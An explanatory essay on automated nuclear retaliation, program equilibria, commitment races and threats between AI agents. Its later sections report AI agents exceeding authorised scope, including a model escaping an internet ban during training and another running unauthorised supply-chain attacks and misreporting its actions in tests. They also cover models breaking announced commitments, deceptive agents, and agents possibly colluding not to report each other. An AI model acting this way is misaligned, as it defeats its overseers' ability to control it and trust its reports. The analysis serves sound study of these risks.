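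The Patriot computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, which made them far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew sent an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft should have answered, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler signal. Much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

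The Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course. UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) reports that another Patriot shot down an American F-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

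The minute helped the soldiers little because almost everything they knew came from the machine that had made the mistake. Petrov could look at a picture the algorithm had not used, and the Soviet missile officers knew enough about the wider situation to doubt their order. A human check helps most when the person has separate information, time to use it and permission to disbelieve the computer. The officers of June 1980 had separate information but deferred to their checklists.

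### Podvig on where automation is dangerous

These cases support Podvig's view that automating the assessment of a warning is more dangerous than automating the final launch step. He makes the same point about the United States. A president who is told with confidence that 200 missiles are incoming is formally free to do nothing, but has no independent way to check the warning.

This argument has limits, because a false warning usually disappears if the person making the final decision waits long enough. The June 1980 display, for example, cleared within minutes. Perimeter waits until it detects explosions, so a bad assessment should do less damage in Russia than in a country that plans to launch before any warheads land.

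Russia may be giving up some of that protection. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine said it could use nuclear weapons if it had reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies. The 2024 version added a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons, and did not say that they had to be nuclear. Podvig thinks that this wording may be meant to keep adversaries uncertain and that the procedures have probably not changed. If Russia did begin launching on warning, every false alarm would become more dangerous.

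### How many false triggers are too many?

Suppose that automatic retaliation would cut the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from 0.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. The system would remove 0.4 percentage points of risk, so it would lower the total risk only if the yearly chance of a false trigger were below 0.4 per cent, or about one in 250 years.

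Leaders could do better by switching it on only in a crisis. Let *a* be the yearly chance of attack without the system, *b* the chance with it, and *s* the share of the year for which it is on. If *f* is the rate of false triggers per year of operation, the system lowers the total risk when

*f* < (*a* − *b*) / *s*.

If the system is on 2 per cent of the time, about a week a year, and all its benefit falls in that week, it can tolerate a false-trigger rate of 0.004 / 0.02, or 20 per cent per year of operation. That is one false trigger in five years of operation, or 250 calendar years. This is the best numerical argument for Belyakov's plan and for the American one. It is weaker if surprise attacks also happen outside recognised crises. If only half the benefit fell in that week, the tolerable rate would fall to 10 per cent.

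The American record gives a rough idea of how many false alarms a dead hand would have to rule out. In 1979 and 1980 officers held between 1,500 and 2,000 of the lowest-level missile conferences a year, all prompted by real physical signals such as rocket launches. They judged that fewer than 100 a year involved potential threats to North America. NORAD estimated that computers and communications equipment also produced false messages two or three times a year.

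Counting only those false messages, at 2.5 a year, a system that was always on could launch in response to no more than about one in 625, while a system that was on for one week a year could launch in response to one in twelve. Three algorithms that were each fooled independently by one false message in ten would all be fooled by only one in a thousand, which would meet both limits. But if one fault in twenty corrupted the data that all three received, as the chip did when it sent false numbers to several command centres, at least 5 per cent of false messages would fool all three. The crisis-only system would still meet its limit, but the one that was always on would produce about thirty times as many false triggers as its limit allows.

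The false-trigger rate matters most during a crisis, when both sides move forces and may jam or attack each other's sensors. Tests in quiet years could make the system look much safer than it is. Even without this problem, engineers would need about 15 years of operation without a false trigger to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 20 per cent a year. If they tested the system for only one week a year, that would take more than 750 years. They could run it continuously with the launch link disconnected, but most of the testing would still take place outside a crisis.

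The break-even rule also counts a deliberate attack and a false trigger as equally bad. If the enemy's attack would have been small and the automatic response enormous, the tolerable rate of false triggers should be lower. It should also be lower if the automatic response to a real attack could be excessive. A president might have answered a single missile with restraint, but the machine would carry out whatever response he had chosen in advance for the most similar scenario.

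The rule also omits the adversary's reaction. If Russia built a similar system in response, the two systems' combined false triggers would have to stay within the same 0.4 per cent, unless the Russian system deterred further attacks. A false American launch would also cause real nuclear explosions on Russian territory, which Perimeter's detectors would correctly report.

People can also launch by mistake, and counting the errors they would make under the present arrangements strengthens the case for automation. If a hurried president would start a needless war in 0.1 per cent of years, and the system reliably prevented this, the tolerable error rate for a system that was always on would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 per cent. Self-deterrence might produce such a benefit, because a leader who trusts the backup can wait. But the American system would launch before any explosion, so it would be a poor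 way to gain time.

### What governments have promised

Governments have so far promised to keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Antony Blinken, President Biden's secretary of state, said that artificial intelligence "should not be in the loop" when a country decides how and when to use a nuclear weapon. In November 2024 Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control that decision. Their statement was a political commitment with no way to check whether either side was keeping it.

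Under American law, the president alone can order a nuclear launch. He does not need the agreement of Congress, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him, according to the Congressional Research Service, which Lowther and McGiffin quote. The annual defence act that Biden signed in December 2024 also made it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A later Congress could change this policy.

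In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. Most member states supported it, but the United States and Russia, which have the largest nuclear arsenals, voted against it.

An American dead hand might not break these promises. Lowther and McGiffin say their design avoids giving AI authority to decide, because the president would have chosen every response himself. But he might have chosen it years earlier, for a scenario that only resembled the actual attack, and algorithms would determine whether there was an attack at all. The Biden–Xi statement does not define human control precisely enough to settle whether this design would comply. It also does not cover how computers assess a warning, so a government could keep its promise while its officers approved whatever the computers reported.

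## Programs that read each other and retaliate by rule

In a case study called "Dead Hands and Automated Deterrence", Hammond and colleagues describe Perimeter as an automated system that the Soviet Union developed to make its commitment to retaliate credible by guaranteeing a nuclear launch if its leaders could no longer act. Once the system was triggered, they write, people would have had little chance to override the launch or calm the crisis. They warn that AI agents with equally inflexible commitments could gain short-term advantages or trust at the risk of uncontrolled escalation.

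The record supports only part of this description. Soviet designers built Perimeter to work after the leaders were dead, and nobody could have recalled a launch order once the command missiles had broadcast it. But the best evidence suggests that duty officers would have made the final decision, and that the General Staff rejected the automatic trigger. Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, which the case study cites, also describes a crew making that decision. Perimeter also could not have made a threat credible to Washington while Washington did not know about it. The case study fits the automatic, announced system that Belyakov wanted in 1985 much better than the one that went on duty.

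Perimeter is therefore a better example of officers who considered giving up control and decided against it than of a country trapped by its own machine. The warning about AI depends on whether an AI agent can bind itself to retaliate in a way others can check, not on this history. Theorists began working on a simple version of this problem in the 1980s, using programs that read each other's code.

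### A program that cooperates with its copy

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. The usual example starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the table, player A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
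| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting whether B cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how players can sustain cooperation by submitting programs that read each other. His program compares its own text with the other player's. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so Tennenholtz called the pair a program equilibrium.

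*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of making one side's choice depend on the other's back at least to Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining. Tennenholtz's program also deals with Schelling's doubt about threats. A defender who decides after an attack can reconsider, but with Tennenholtz's program each side fixes its punishment before either acts, and the other side can read it.

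The Prisoner's Dilemma makes retaliating by rule look easier than it is, because defecting against a defector is in the punisher's own interest. In the earlier attack example, however, retaliation left the defender worse off by a further 10. A program could carry out that punishment too, but only if its owner could not replace it after the attack.

### Repairing the exact match

Tennenholtz's program is fragile. Programmers often leave comments in their code, which don't affect how it runs, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a comment in one copy would make the other defect against it. Two programmers who both wanted to cooperate would then get a payoff of 1 each. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, thought a population of such programs would be "akin to an all-out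 war between incompatible cliques". If the punishment were an attack instead of a lost payoff, a stray comment would trigger one by mistake.

A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of them all in advance. Barasz and colleagues instead used a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, FairBot cannot cooperate with a program that defects against it.

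When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove. Mutual defection and mutual cooperation look equally consistent with this rule. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, determines which one occurs. It applies to proof systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself.

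If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" has a proof, then each FairBot can prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and the statement is true. The proof system can carry out this reasoning itself, because it uses only the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement without assuming that a proof exists. Both FairBots' searches therefore succeed, and both cooperate.

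A real computer cannot search for a proof forever, but two FairBots that search only for proofs up to a fixed length still cooperate if the limit is high enough, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since checked results of this kind in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), using Lean, software that verifies each step of a proof. FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or one has an extra comment in its code.

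FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, passing up a payoff of 5. Barasz and colleagues considered this a fault and designed PrudentBot, which also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects against the program that always cooperates. Among programs like PrudentBot, an agent that visibly never retaliates gets 0, which gives its owner a reason to add a threat.

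A program can also run the other program to find out what it does. But if each program runs the other, which runs the first, and so on, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with randomness. Its program has a small probability of cooperating without running the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two of these programs meet, a simulation in the chain eventually cooperates without starting another, and each program before it copies that cooperation. If the probability is 5 per cent, the chain has 20 steps on average.

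Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. His program is slightly exploitable. A program that always defects against it gets 5 in one case out of twenty and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2, much less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

Simulating an opponent may also make extortion easier. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites earlier work showing that simulation can leave players worse off by making new threats possible. Someone who can run a copy of an opponent's agent can presumably test one demand after another to find the largest one it will accept.

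### An unfair bargain that neither side can improve

These programs all share the gains equally, but the theory doesn't require this. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, which is what game theorists call a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. The theorem uses each player's threat point, the most he can get when the other player tries to minimize his payoff. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat point is 1 for both players, because the best reply to a defector is to defect. Any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least 1 can result from a program equilibrium.

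Suppose both players submit a program with the following rule. If the two programs' texts match, A cooperates half the time and B always cooperates. If they differ, the program defects. A then gets 3 half the time and 5 the other half, an average of 4. B gets 3 or 0, an average of 1.5. If B submits any other program, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. A cannot do better by switching either, because B's program would then defect against A.

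A could demand even more. If he defected two times in three, he would average 4.33 and B would average exactly 1, so B would have nothing to lose by refusing. Unequal bargains also reduce the players' combined payoff. At 4 and 1.5, they share 5.5, compared with 6 when both always cooperate.

The threat works because B still gets more than the 1 he would get in the ordinary game. Readable code makes A's threat believable, but it does not make it fair. It also does not determine which outcome the players will reach, since the equal split, the unequal split and mutual defection are all equilibria. If both players insist on 4, their programs will not match and both will get 1.

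A bargain that is fair to both players can still hurt other people. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of price-matching clauses. When every shop promises to match a competitor's price, no shop can win customers by cutting its own, so they can all charge what a monopolist would. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI agents assigned to check each other's work might similarly agree not to report each other's faults if they can read each other. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation. People who rely on one agent to catch another's mistakes may therefore want the agents to know less about each other, although agents need to know more about each other to read each other's threats.

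### Can anyone read an AI agent?

FairBot is a few lines of code, but a large language model's policy is stored in billions of numbers, and nobody can read those numbers and work out how the model will respond to an attack. A model could instead write a short program that others can read, and let the program act for it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models can write and understand such programs.

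The researchers first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names. Its accuracy fell only to 84 per cent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. However, the programs were short and the opponent was the simplest possible.

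A level of accuracy that makes a threat believable may be far too low for deciding when to retaliate. An attacker who could read a retaliatory program correctly 88 per cent of the time would easily be deterred in the earlier example, where a 9 per cent chance of retaliation was enough. But an agent that punished every program it read as hostile, and misread 12 per cent of the harmless ones, would punish about one harmless program in eight.

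Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 play each other for ten rounds, writing a new program before each round. They told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents often tried to exploit weaknesses in their opponents' programs, and only they used feints with any frequency, but they did not do much better than their opponents. In an evolutionary simulation where successful types of agent became more common, both the honest and the deceptive types could survive in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the agents told only to maximise their score took over.

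The agents could see all of each other's code, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge may be unrealistic. Each program also bound its author for only one round.

Outside such experiments, agents will usually know much less about each other. Duclaux and colleagues point out that other agents may be able to question a deployed model without seeing its weights, or may know only which company made it. They would then have to rely partly on the model's promises, and current models give them little reason to trust those.

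*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models in six games. In each game, the models stated a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When a model broke its word, it had usually planned to do so before making the announcement. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another. Some models treated other agents' announcements as binding, while others treated them as carrying no commitment, so the same threat might deter one model but not another.

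*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that language-model agents also broke contracts when doing so benefited them. Telling them not to break contracts made them more reliable, but often substantially reduced what they gained from the contract. This is a problem for using such agents as deterrents, because retaliation after an attack is the clearest case of a promise that has become inconvenient to keep.

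A third party can enforce the agreement instead, much as in the house buyer's bet. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents negotiated contracts before playing, and either a program or another language model then enforced the terms. With this arrangement, the other side has to trust an enforcer that may misread the contract, and whoever controls the enforcer can release the agent from its threat.

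### The operator's hand on the switch

Even if someone could show that a particular model would certainly retaliate, its owner would still have to prove that he was running that model. Hammond and colleagues list cryptographic methods that might help, including a "proof of inference", which would let outsiders confirm that a stated model had produced a given answer. Such a proof would not show that the owner will use the same model tomorrow. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that commitments made in code become unreliable when someone can change the code after the other side has inspected it.

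The owner also controls what the model observes and what it can do. Without changing the model, he could feed it false reports that no attack is under way, or disconnect it from the weapon. An outsider would therefore have to verify the sensors, the model and the model's link to the weapon, and keep verifying them until the danger had passed.

OpenAI's recent decisions show how much control an operator normally keeps. On 28 September 2026 the company said it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had designed to do complex tasks with little human help. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model also failed to report its actions accurately. OpenAI planned to find out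 what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

If another country or company had been relying on that model's threat to retaliate, the threat would have disappeared with the release, or changed with the next round of training. It is usually good that an operator can withdraw a model, but this also means the threat is binding only while the operator is willing to keep the model in service and unchanged.

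The operator may also be too slow. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model got around a ban on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. That may be fast enough for an experiment that goes wrong, but software could retaliate in seconds. AI threats are therefore most likely to be binding in fast exchanges, such as computer attacks, where nobody has time to call off the retaliation.

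An agent that exceeds its authorised scope is especially unsuited to controlling a retaliatory threat. It might retaliate when its instructions forbid it, or decide that an order to stand down doesn't apply. The UK's AI Security Institute saw an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, exceed its scope in tests before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unauthorised software supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. The model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

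These were simulations with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off, and none of the reported tests involved retaliation. But Schelling thought a deterrent threat needed to come with an assurance that the other side would be safe if it held back. If an agent reinterprets its own limits, the other side loses that assurance.

### Ten million encounters

Perimeter was one system, and its designers expected leaders to switch it on only in a crisis, but AI agents could meet each other constantly. If a type of agent always retaliates, and mistakes a harmless act for an attack once in a million encounters, it will carry out ten wrongful retaliations on average over ten million encounters. The chance of none is about 1 in 22,000.

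Whether this is acceptable depends on the punishment. If the agent wrongly refuses to trade with ten customers, the loss is small and their owners can complain, but if it disables the computers of ten hospitals by mistake, people may die before anyone discovers the error. By the break-even rule for false triggers, the policy does more good than harm only if the attacks it prevents would have been worse than its wrongful retaliations.

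A threat that deters attacks also raises the share of retaliation that is mistaken. Suppose agents retaliate by mistake 10 times in ten million encounters. If one encounter in 10,000 is a real attack, they also answer 1,000 real attacks, so about 1 per cent of their retaliation is wrongful. If the threat deters all but one of those attacks, the agents still make their 10 mistakes, and about 91 per cent of their retaliation hits someone who did nothing wrong.

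Human review would help, but in the first case a reviewer would approve 100 correct retaliations for every mistaken one and might stop checking carefully. In the second, the reviewer would see only 11 cases and should reject nearly all of them, but could also reject the justified one.

Engineers might be able to measure such a low error rate. About three million tests without a mistake would give them 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below one in a million, and software can run that many. But the tests would have to resemble the situations the agent will meet, and an attacker will look for situations the tests missed. The AI Security Institute also noted that awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some of Astra's behaviour.

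The mistakes behind the average of ten might also come in clusters. Unlike the Soviet officers who each judged the mistaken alert of the mid-1970s for themselves, thousands of copies of one model would probably make the same mistake about the same message. Ten wrongful retaliations might then come within a minute, after years without any.

Retaliation can also spread. Hammond and colleagues warn that commitments triggered by a few agents could cascade through a network. A wrongful retaliation looks like an unprovoked attack to its target, which may retaliate in turn. If every agent answers an apparent attack with probability *g*, ten initial mistakes lead to an average of 10*g*/(1 − *g*) retaliations.

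| Chance of answering an apparent attack (*g*) | Average retaliations from ten mistakes |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 99% | 990 |

If the agents always retaliate, the exchange continues until someone stops it or one side can no longer respond. But even a 20 per cent chance of retaliation is more than twice what was needed to deter the attacker in the earlier example. Agents that retaliated only some of the time could therefore keep most of the deterrent effect and avoid most of the damage.

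Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" might therefore suit software better than governments, because a programmer can set the probability exactly and others can read it in the code. But those readers would have to trust the source of the random numbers, since an owner could secretly rerun the program until it gave the answer he wanted. The models that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested were also significantly worse at predicting programs that used randomness.

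## When two agents bind themselves at the same time

Programs that read each other can hold both sides to a bargain once the programs match, but each side may submit a program for its preferred bargain before seeing the other's program. The AI researcher Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents could have strong reasons to do this. In a commitment race, each side tries to bind itself before the other does, and both can end up bound to incompatible demands.

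Kokotajlo was thinking of agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in. It will also give in to any threat it believes, unless it needs to protect its reputation. When two of them meet, the one that binds itself first gets its way and the other adapts.

Which agent commits "first" depends on what each one knows, not on clock time. An agent comes second if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, because it then has to treat that commitment as fixed. Learning about the other side can therefore weaken an agent's position, which gives it a reason to commit before it has thought carefully or found out whom it is dealing with.

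Kokotajlo gave several reasons to expect this problem to be worse for AI than for people. An agent that can alter its own code can make a lifelong commitment at once, and others may find that commitment easier to believe. Some agents may also be hard to punish, or have little reputation to lose. He called his claims "weakly held" and did not think disaster was the default outcome, but in a note added in September 2020 he ranked the problem among the most important to think about.

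### Dividing ten

Two agents, A and B, must divide something worth 10. Each can stay flexible, or bind itself to demand 7 and do great harm if it gets less. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B stays flexible | B binds |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| A binds | 7, 3 | −100, −100 |

If B sees that A has bound itself, B takes 3, since the alternative is −100. If neither can see what the other has done, each has to guess. Both outcomes in which one agent binds itself and the other stays flexible are stable, but the game doesn't determine which agent gets the 7.

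If the agents are in identical positions, the natural solution is the one in which both bind with the same probability *p*. At that probability, binding and staying flexible must be equally good:

7(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 5(1 − *p*) + 3*p*,

which gives *p* = 2/105, or about 1.9 per cent. Both agents then bind in *p*² of encounters, or about one in 2,750. Each averages 4.96, only slightly less than an equal split. But over ten million encounters there would be about 3,600 disasters, although every agent had chosen sensibly and all the software had worked.

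The low rate depends on each agent knowing how likely the other is to bind. An agent should bind whenever it thinks that probability is below 1.9 per cent. If each were 99 per cent sure the other had stayed flexible, both would bind, and the disaster would be certain.

It also depends on how bad the disaster is. If a clash leaves each agent with −*D*, each binds with probability 2/(5 + *D*).

| Payoff to each in a clash | Chance that an agent binds | Share of encounters that end in a clash | Average loss to each, compared with an equal split |
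|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 16% | 0.80 |
| −10 | 13% | 1.8% | 0.27 |
| −100 | 1.9% | 0.04% | 0.04 |
| −1,000 | 0.2% | 0.0004% | 0.004 |

When a clash would be worse, agents bind themselves so much less often that they lose less on average, but only if they know how bad the clash would be. If both believed a clash would leave them with −10 when the true figure was −100, they would bind 13 per cent of the time, clash about once in 56 encounters, and receive an average payoff of 3.13. Agents that commit in haste are likely to make this kind of mistake.

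### Strikes, wages and twelve euros

Economists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to software. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) credits *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) with the first formal model of Schelling's commitment tactics. In Crawford's model, two bargainers announce their demands at the same time, before either knows how much backing down would hurt him. A union leader, for example, may not know how angry the members would be. Each bargainer then learns how much it would hurt him, but not how much it would hurt the other. If the demands are incompatible, each decides whether to stick to his demand or accept the other's offer, and if both stick, they reach no deal.

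In a simple version, a side that backs down loses either nothing or more than the whole prize is worth. Dutta shows that if the larger loss has a probability below one half, every equilibrium includes some chance of breakdown. Weak commitments may be no safer than strong ones, because each side expects that the other will probably be able to back down and is tempted to make a bold demand.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) found that clashes could be the normal result when negotiators can make irrevocable commitments at a small cost. Either one side gets everything or, if the two behave alike, they probably fail to agree. The finding is in *Disagreement and Authority*, a working paper from the year before their main article on the subject.

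A simplified version of their game shows why. The prize is 10, and two flexible negotiators split it evenly. Binding reduces a negotiator's payoff by 0.1. A bound negotiator demands everything, and if both are bound, neither gets any of the prize. If the opponent binds with probability *p*, binding and staying flexible are equally good when 10(1 − *p*) − 0.1 = 5(1 − *p*), so each binds 98 per cent of the time and 96 per cent of negotiations fail. Giving in to a bound opponent brings nothing in this game, the same as a clash, so caution has little value. In the division example, a flexible agent could still get 3 and avoid losing 100.

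A 2008 article models commitments that can fail, and Dutta reports that both sides in this model always try to commit to taking everything. Suppose they are dividing 10 units and each attempt works half the time. If the other side tries to commit, a side gets an average of 3.75 units by trying too and 2.5 by not trying. When both try, both succeed in one negotiation out of four, and neither gets anything. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* points out that this result applies when the parties can commit only before the talks begin.

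Dutta's own model gives a more hopeful result. He lets the penalty for backing down take any value in a range, and both sides learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. If they face the same penalty, disagreement disappears. A bold demand leaves the opponent less to gain by conceding, so he is more likely to hold out, which makes the demand less attractive. If the same is true of AI agents, a moderate penalty that both can see may be safer than a commitment that nobody can undo.

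People have also done better than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of players divided 12 euros. One player proposed a split, and if the pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the other player got nothing. When only the responder could commit in advance, the theory predicted that a selfish responder would demand 10 euros, but responders mostly asked for about half. When both could commit at the same time, with no way to back down, both tended to commit to half, and by the late rounds they wasted almost none of the money. Players who could not commit still lost money to rejected offers.

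Both players could see the midpoint of twelve euros without discussing it. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems without such a shared standard. Each resolves to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different mathematical definitions of fairness, so when they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

His two definitions, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions, can easily give different results. Suppose A and B divide 10 units and B has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution is the split with the largest product of the two gains, which is 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the units in proportion to the most each could use, 10 and 5, so A gets 6.67 and B gets 3.33. If A insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B on the Nash solution, they demand 11.67 units in total, even though neither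 is trying to cheat the other.

### Threats that can coexist

Both agents in the division example make compellent threats: each will do harm unless the other hands over 7, and no division of 10 can satisfy both. Two deterrent threats can coexist indefinitely, because each side only has to leave the other alone. If the United States had built a dead hand that waited for nuclear explosions on American soil, it could have run alongside Perimeter for decades, and neither country would have gained much by building its system first. Only an attack or a false trigger would have set either system off.

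Two threats are compatible if both sides can act in a way that triggers neither. If countries A and B both claim an empty island and each threatens to attack if the other lands, both can stay away. But if A's soldiers already live there and A has bound itself to defend the island, B may regard the soldiers as invaders, threaten to expel them and call this self-defence. Both sides describe their threats as deterrent, but one side has to give way, even if every sensor works perfectly.

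Khrushchev's threat to answer Western tanks in Berlin with rockets was ambiguous in this way. He saw it as deterring a Western move, but Western governments saw it as a demand that they stop defending something they already had. Kahn's two criminal codes, each banning the other side's machine, would have conflicted for a similar reason.

Software agents could do the same over much smaller matters. One company's agent might check every computer it connects to for security weaknesses. Another company's agent might treat any such check as an attack and disable the computer it came from. Both rules are defensive and both programs work correctly, but the second agent would disable the first agent's computer when the two first connected.

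Two agents' deterrent commitments are compatible only if the two sides agree on who has what and on what counts as an attack. Perimeter's definition of an attack was unusually clear, because governments seldom disagree about whether a nuclear weapon has exploded on a country's territory. AI agents would more often have to judge cases of unauthorised access, copied data or broken contracts, about which honest owners may disagree. Threats meant only to deter could then turn out to be compellent, pressing the other side to change what it is already doing.

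### Commitments with an escape clause

An agent could bind itself to demand 7 but include a clause that lets it yield if the other agent has also bound itself. It would split the prize equally with another agent that has the same clause, taking 5, and would accept 3 from an agent without one.

But an agent without the clause would still get 7 against an agent with it, and two agents without it would still get −100 each. These are the payoffs in the original table, with the clause in place of flexibility, so each agent would still bind itself rigidly in 2 cases out of 105.

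To remove the reward for rigidity, the yielding agent has to refuse now and then. If it accepts a rigid demand for 7 only 98 per cent of the time, the rigid agent averages 4.86, less than the 5 it could have had by using the clause itself. Refusing also hurts the yielding agent, which averages only 0.94 against an opponent that makes the demand anyway, so the rule works best if nobody ever makes such a demand. Both sides have to know about the rule before they bind themselves, trust the random draw, and agree that 5 is fair. An agent that sincerely believes it deserves 7 may regard the refusals as bullying.

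Another option is to weaken all commitments. Tatur finds in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that as both players lose the power to commit, the result approaches a general form of the Nash bargaining solution. But weakening every commitment would also weaken useful ones, such as deterrent threats, which only work above some minimum probability. Commitments that wear off over time cause delays. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), negotiators can bind themselves again once an old commitment has lapsed, and the talks become a war of attrition.

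Some writers expect highly capable AI to solve the problem by itself. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025 about artificial superintelligence, argued that an agent could resist pressure by not simulating the other side until it had committed. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, leaving only the claim that the method could keep a slight overlap between two commitments from becoming a disaster. That would still be valuable. In the example of the two fairness standards, the demands overlap by 1.67 units, and if each side gave up half of that, A would get 5.83 and B 4.17. But they would have to agree in advance to split the overlap equally, and both would have to avoid exaggerating their demands to get more from the split.

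### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives his AI agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something he cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to herself and with the same chance of success. If Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

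The agent has to take the harmless threat as seriously as the harmful one. Suppose that in the division example, half of the 100 that each side loses in a clash is damage done by the other side, and surrogate goals would prevent that half. If the agents kept bargaining as though they would lose 100, they would clash as rarely as before, and the average loss to each owner would fall from 0.038 to 0.020. If they bargained as though they would lose only 50, they would bind more often and clash about once in 756 encounters. The average loss would then rise to 0.073, nearly double what it was without surrogate goals.

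Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a normal and a harmless version of the threat. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spread rumours about him or to burn its own money. Training a model further on examples worked much better than instructing it to adopt the surrogate goal. So did using three separate prompts, in which the model first detected a harmless threat, then rewrote it as the normal one, and finally answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. If the model had seen the original, it might have refused because its owner was safe. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

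At first, some models never gave in to any threat, while others often gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers adjusted the instructions to get more varied and sensible behaviour before they tested the surrogate goals. The models were old, and the researchers did the further training on GPT-3.5 in April 2024.

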